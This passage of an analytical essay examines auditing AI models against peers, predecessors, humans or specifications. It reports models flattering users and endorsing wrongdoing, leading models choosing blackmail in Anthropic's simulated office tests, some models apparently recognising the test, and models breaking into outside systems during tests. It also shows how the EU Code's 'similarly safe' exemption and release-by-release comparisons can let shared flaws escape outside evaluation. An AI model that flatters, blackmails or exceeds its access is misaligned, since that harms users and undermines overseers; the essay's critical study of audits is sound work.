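Comparing the models with people could help, but Spiro did not calculate how strongly individual people's errors correlated on these questions. The study instead cites earlier research, which found a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Supporting the claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's would require having people and models answer the same questions.

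The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Comparing the three models with each other would hardly have revealed this, and Spiro could measure it only because the outcomes were known.

Comparing the models with people might not have revealed it either, at least on some topics. On the technology questions, the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points on average. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was also 25 points too high on the technology questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, though there were only 16. Spiro suggests that the models learned such biases from human writing.

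### Tests that need no second model

Software testers can check programs against a written specification to catch faults that all the programs share. A compiler that breaks the C standard is wrong even if every other compiler breaks it in the same way. A specification can also contain mistakes, and every program written from it may inherit them. Knight and Leveson reduced this risk by using a specification that had been tested and corrected in an earlier experiment. A calculator can check a network that adds numbers, because the specification is arithmetic, but nobody can write down in advance the right output for a network that summarises reports.

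The other remedy, the metamorphic test, requires the tester to know less. The tester needs only a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, not the right output for any input. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so a tester can catch a faulty sine function by checking whether the two results match, without knowing the correct value of either.

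The driving network that crashed when the picture got darker would fail a metamorphic test, because a slightly darker view of the same bend should not reverse the steering. Pei and colleagues found the fault by comparing networks, but this network's outputs on the two pictures were enough to reveal it. If all the networks had switched from left to right on the darker picture, comparing them would not have exposed the fault, but each would still have failed the metamorphic test.

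Adversarial examples break a relation of the same kind, since a change that nobody can see should not change the label. Nearly all ordinary classifiers break it, and a tester can show this for each one separately. A tester could check Spiro's forecasters in a similar way, because the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one. If a model leans towards "yes" however the question is worded, its two answers will tend to add up to more than one, and the tester can see this before the outcome is known.

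A failed metamorphic test shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but not which. Someone also has to decide which relations between outputs must hold, so each relation partly specifies how the model should behave. For example, a slightly darker road should not change how a driving model steers, but a much darker one may be a good reason to slow down.

The main weakness of these tests is that a model can be consistently wrong. "The doctor stopped the student" and "The student was stopped by the doctor" mean the same thing, so a model should draw the same conclusions from both. Most of the BERT copies would often pass this test for the wrong reason. They followed the shared-word rule, so they tended to conclude from either sentence that the student stopped the doctor.

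Goel and colleagues recommend formal consistency checks for models that evaluate other models, but these checks have the same limit. They could detect a judge that accepts an answer in one wording and rejects it in another, but not one that accepts the same false answer every time.

A well-chosen relation can still catch some consistent errors. Adding a D to the end of "DEEPSEEK" raises the number of Ds by one, so a model that answers 2 for both words fails the test. But a model that always counts one too many passes by answering 2 and then 3, and the tester has to count the letters to find the mistake.

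## Audits that judge a model by its peers or its predecessor

When users describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, chatbots often blame the other person. Researchers call this tendency to flatter users and take their side sycophancy. An engineer who compared the leading models with one another would see little wrong with any of them, because they all do it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people instead.

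### Flattery measured against people

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The test had 11,587 prompts, most of them about something the user had done or might do. They calculated the share of replies that endorsed the user's action, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate (%) | Models' average lead over people (percentage points) |
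|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39 | 48 |
| Posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0 | 51 |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | no baseline | 47 (the models' plain rate) |

The main reported result is that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. That figure seems to be the average of the last column, which would make it a difference in percentage points. If so, the models sided with the user on about 87 per cent of ordinary advice questions, compared with 39 per cent for people.

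The second row contains a zero because the researchers chose only posts whose authors the readers had voted against. Some readers probably sided with the authors. The researchers also tried other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers, and their conclusion held. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the posts, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

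According to The Decoder, even the least flattering of the eleven models flattered users far more often than humans did. An engineer might use the eleven models as the reference class and flag any whose rate of flattery was more than two standard deviations above the average. By Cantelli's inequality, this rule could flag at most two models, however high all the rates were. A model that endorsed half of the condemned Reddit authors would be close to the average and pass.

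Cheng and colleagues also tested whether flattery does harm, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, and were 28 and 21 per cent less willing, respectively, to apologise or make amends. Telling participants that a person, not an AI, had written the reply made no significant difference to these effects.

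In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either flattered them or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering version felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. That version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The experiments had no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism.

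Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use the model again. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore see flattery as a strength. Cheng and colleagues think that training models to please users has probably already made them more flattering. If it has, the selected-effects account may classify flattery as a function of these models.

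### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model working as a company's e-mail agent could block an imminent decision by blackmailing an employee. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the post, which reported that systems from every major provider tested showed "at least some willingness" to do this kind of harm. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

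Blackmail rates varied considerably between models, though leading models from several developers chose blackmail in most runs. Anthropic has since reported much lower rates for its newer models, some of which show signs of recognising the test. Ranking the models would show which were worst, but a company choosing an e-mail agent would gain little from learning that the model it is considering blackmails people about as often as most, because blackmail is unacceptable however common it is.

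In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission questioned both companies about safety incidents. But one incident per developer does not establish a shared rate of such incidents.

### The European rule on similar models

Some rules and company policies for managing AI risk also rely on comparisons between models. They concern how much risk is acceptable, so a developer who uses one is not claiming that every part of its model does its job. The parallel with the common-malfunction objection is only that comparing two models does not reveal a fault they share, whether the engineer is looking for malfunctions or for unacceptable risks.

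The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

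Under that chapter, a developer normally has to bring in independent evaluators to test a model for serious risks such as large-scale cyber-attacks. It may skip this for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In that case, it also doesn't have to give evaluators free access to the released model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report either.

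A new model qualifies if it meets these conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences between the models that could materially raise the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it higher.

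A flaw that both models share cannot disqualify the new one, because the audit is based on differences between them. For example, the new model could meet every condition even if both models would help an attacker who phrased a request in a certain unusual way.

The Code guards against this through its requirements for the reference model. The developer must know enough about how that model works, and there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The model should lose its reference status once someone discovers a serious flaw in it, and the developer then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. So the rule can let a shared flaw through only if nobody has noticed it. But the exemption also removes the outside evaluators, who are among the people most likely to notice such a flaw.

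The exemption is limited, since the developer must still evaluate the new model and judge its risk acceptable. It also makes sense in some cases. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and protects the others in a similar way, repeating all the work for the smaller ones would add little. The result for the smaller models then depends on direct tests of the largest one.

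The rule is weaker when nobody has tested the reference model directly. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025, when the chapter appeared, can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. A model that skipped outside evaluation because it resembled an earlier one can apparently also serve as the reference for a later model, provided its developer completed the other steps and reported to the EU's AI Office. Outside evaluators might then never test any model in the series.

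Small changes can also add up when each model is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose a developer accepts any rise of up to 3 percentage points in the rate of some harmful behaviour. If the rate rises by 2 points with each release, every release passes, but after ten releases the rate is 20 points higher. Comparing each release with the original model would catch the rise at the second release, when it reached 4 points, but would not show whether the original model's rate was acceptable.

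### Rules where the comparison is the point

The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. These requirements exist mainly to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights. A thief gains little by stealing a weak model when a stronger one is free, so comparing models is a suitable test here. Both models may be dangerous, but guarding the weaker one would hardly reduce the danger.

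The AI Act uses a comparison to decide which models are subject to special duties. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. On a literal reading, an unchanged model could stop meeting this definition because its competitors had improved. Similarly, Mr Smith's heart would become normal under Boorse's definition if other men's hearts weakened.

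This is more defensible for the Act. The law also presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than a certain amount of computation, and the safety chapter's drafters expect that fixed threshold to catch hundreds of models within a few years. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for only about five to fifteen developers, and they urge the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. A moving threshold lets regulators concentrate on new risks, but other rules have to deal with dangerous abilities that have become common.

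### When a competitor drops its safeguards

Some developers' safety frameworks have marginal-risk clauses, which allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released something comparably unsafe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one. To use it, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

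Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic itself would add little to the risk. The version that took effect in February 2026 also drops the company's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

In July 2026 the AI Office discussed such clauses with the Code's signatories. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office will accept them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The developer must document which competing model it is using as a reference and which checks it will still run. The Office has not settled how to establish that a competitor's model is less safe.

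A hypothetical example shows why it is right to be strict. Five developers each have a model that could help attackers. If all five models have safeguards, the chance of a disaster in a given year is 1 per cent. One unprotected model raises it to 10 per cent, because attackers can use that one, and each further unprotected model adds half a percentage point. If all five developers leave their models unprotected, together they raise the chance from 1 per cent to 12, yet each can truthfully say that, given what the other four are doing, its own decision adds only half a point.

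The parallel with the common-malfunction objection is closest here, because the same failing in all five makes each one look acceptable beside the others. The developers do have a valid argument that has no counterpart in Boorse's theory. Any one of them that restored its safeguards alone would reduce the risk by only half a point and might lose customers. That is a reason for a rule that binds all five.

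### Predecessors and the case for comparing

Developers routinely compare a new model with its predecessor in the system card, a report they publish with the model. Anthropic reported its results on false claims this way for Claude Opus 5, as did OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. Such comparisons are good at finding regressions, where the new model does something worse than the old one.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT much more flattering. People noticed because they could compare the new version with the one they had been using. However, Cheng and colleagues later reported high rates of flattery across eleven models, including GPT-4o. Withdrawing an update returns a model to its previous level of flattery, but doesn't show that this level was acceptable.

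Comparison is also cheap, because a developer can run the same prompts through the old and new models without paying people to answer them. With 2,000 prompts for each model, a rise in the endorsement rate from 51 to 55 per cent would be about two and a half times its standard error, so it would probably not be due to chance. Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the test more sensitive.

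A comparison can also be useful when the measurement is flawed. Suppose the program that classifies replies wrongly counts one in ten unflattering replies as flattering. A model that flatters in 40 per cent of its replies would then appear to do so in 46 per cent, and a model that flatters in 60 per cent would appear to do so in 64. The measured difference would be 18 points instead of 20, and an auditor could still tell which model flatters more. A fixed limit of 45 per cent, though, would wrongly fail the first model.

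The most important advantage of comparing models is that it doesn't require agreement on an ideal. Nobody knows exactly how often a good adviser should take the user's side. Many people who ask for advice are in the right, so never siding with users would be as bad as always siding with them. Engineers can still agree that an update has made a model more flattering, though they also have to agree that more flattery is worse.

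### The tugs without radios

A similar question arose in American law in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast a warning of bad weather, and four other tows had taken shelter, partly because their masters had received the reports. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio sets.

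The tugs' owner could point out that few other tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, agreed that there was no general custom but held the tugs unseaworthy anyway. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the masters would have heard the warning on it. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence matches common prudence in most cases, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts had the final say on which precautions were necessary, because some were so important "that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

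The case concerned the owner's conduct, so it is closer to the rules on acceptable risk than to Boorse's theory of function. It gives courts a reason to reject the defence that every other developer omits the same safeguard. Hand treated common practice as evidence of what a careful owner would do, but found that the low price of radios outweighed it. Hausman's exception for teeth is similar.

Fifteen years later, in a case about another barge, Hand expressed the duty to take a precaution as an inequality. An owner should take the precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

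B < P × L.

The inequality does not include other owners' conduct, but that conduct can affect P. Suppose that a disaster in the example of the five developers would cost 10 billion dollars, and that safeguards would cost each developer 20 million dollars a year. A developer whose four competitors have no safeguards would still lower the probability of disaster by half a percentage point, which reduces the expected loss by 50 million dollars, so it ought to keep its safeguards. If safeguards cost each developer 100 million dollars, they would not be worthwhile for that developer alone. But safeguards at all five would cost 500 million dollars and lower the probability by 11 percentage points, reducing the expected loss by 1.1 billion dollars. A court or regulator that applied the inequality to each company separately would excuse all five.

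### Standards that do not depend on other models

A fixed threshold is the simplest alternative. The Code requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached, and to decide in advance how they will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate what the model can do. A model that reaches an unacceptable tier is unacceptable even if every competitor has reached it too.

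The drawback of a threshold is that someone has to choose it. Under the Code, the developer chooses it and has to justify it to the AI Office, but has an interest in making it lenient. If the choice is arbitrary, critics can attack it as easily as they attack Boorse's cut-off. A developer can also train a model to do well on the test without removing the fault. A threshold also covers only what somebody thought to measure. The Code's list of risky tendencies, which is not meant to be complete, includes hallucination and discriminatory bias but has no separate entry for flattery. Cheng and colleagues describe flattery as a currently unregulated harm and suggest that regulators could require audits for it before release.

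**A written specification** is a second option. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office a description of how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which subjects it should refuse. An auditor can then check the model against its developer's stated aims. Blackmailing an employee would violate any plausible specification, so the auditor would not need results from other models.

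Flattery is harder to audit, because even if a specification requires a model to be supportive and honest, the auditor must decide when support becomes dishonest. Writing more detailed instructions takes time, and developers may prefer vague ones that are easy to meet. A specification also depends on its author's aims. If a company wanted its chatbot to flatter customers, a flattering chatbot would meet the specification, and an auditor would need another reason to object.

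Comparison with human performance revealed the flattery that all eleven models shared. Under the Code, developers are also asked to report how their models' scores compare with human baselines, where these apply. But humans are still a population, so the auditor has replaced one reference class with another. The comparison works when people do not share the fault, and it would have worked less well on Spiro's forecasting questions about technology, where people shared the models' bias.

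An auditor also has to decide which people to ask. Cheng and colleagues warn that Reddit readers may have their own norms, and that their English-language prompts and American participants may not represent other cultures. Collecting human answers is slow and expensive, and few people can provide a baseline for specialised work. People's average rate may also be the wrong standard. If friends and relatives are too quick to take someone's side, a model that matches them will be too flattering. A metamorphic test avoids some of these problems. For example, a tester can describe the same quarrel from each side and see whether the model tells both people they were entirely right.

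The remaining option is to compare the model with one trained to lack the flaw. McCoy and colleagues' retrained BERT showed that the failure common to the hundred copies was avoidable. The resistant image classifiers showed that part of the weakness to adversarial examples was avoidable too, though they were less accurate on ordinary images. To audit a model for flattery, a developer could train a copy to criticise users when they deserve it, and then measure what else changed. If the copy gave better advice and was just as useful for other work, the developer would have little excuse for releasing the original.

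Training another copy costs money, though for a fault like flattery a developer could probably train a finished model a little further instead of starting again. Making sure that the copy lacks the flaw is harder. BERT's retrained copies had partly learned new crude rules, and a model trained to criticise users might disagree with everyone. Likewise, Cheng and colleagues' unflattering chatbot was of limited use as a standard because it disapproved of what users had done and so did not show what a fair adviser would say. To tell whether a copy has improved, the developer still needs a test with right answers or people whose judgement it trusts.
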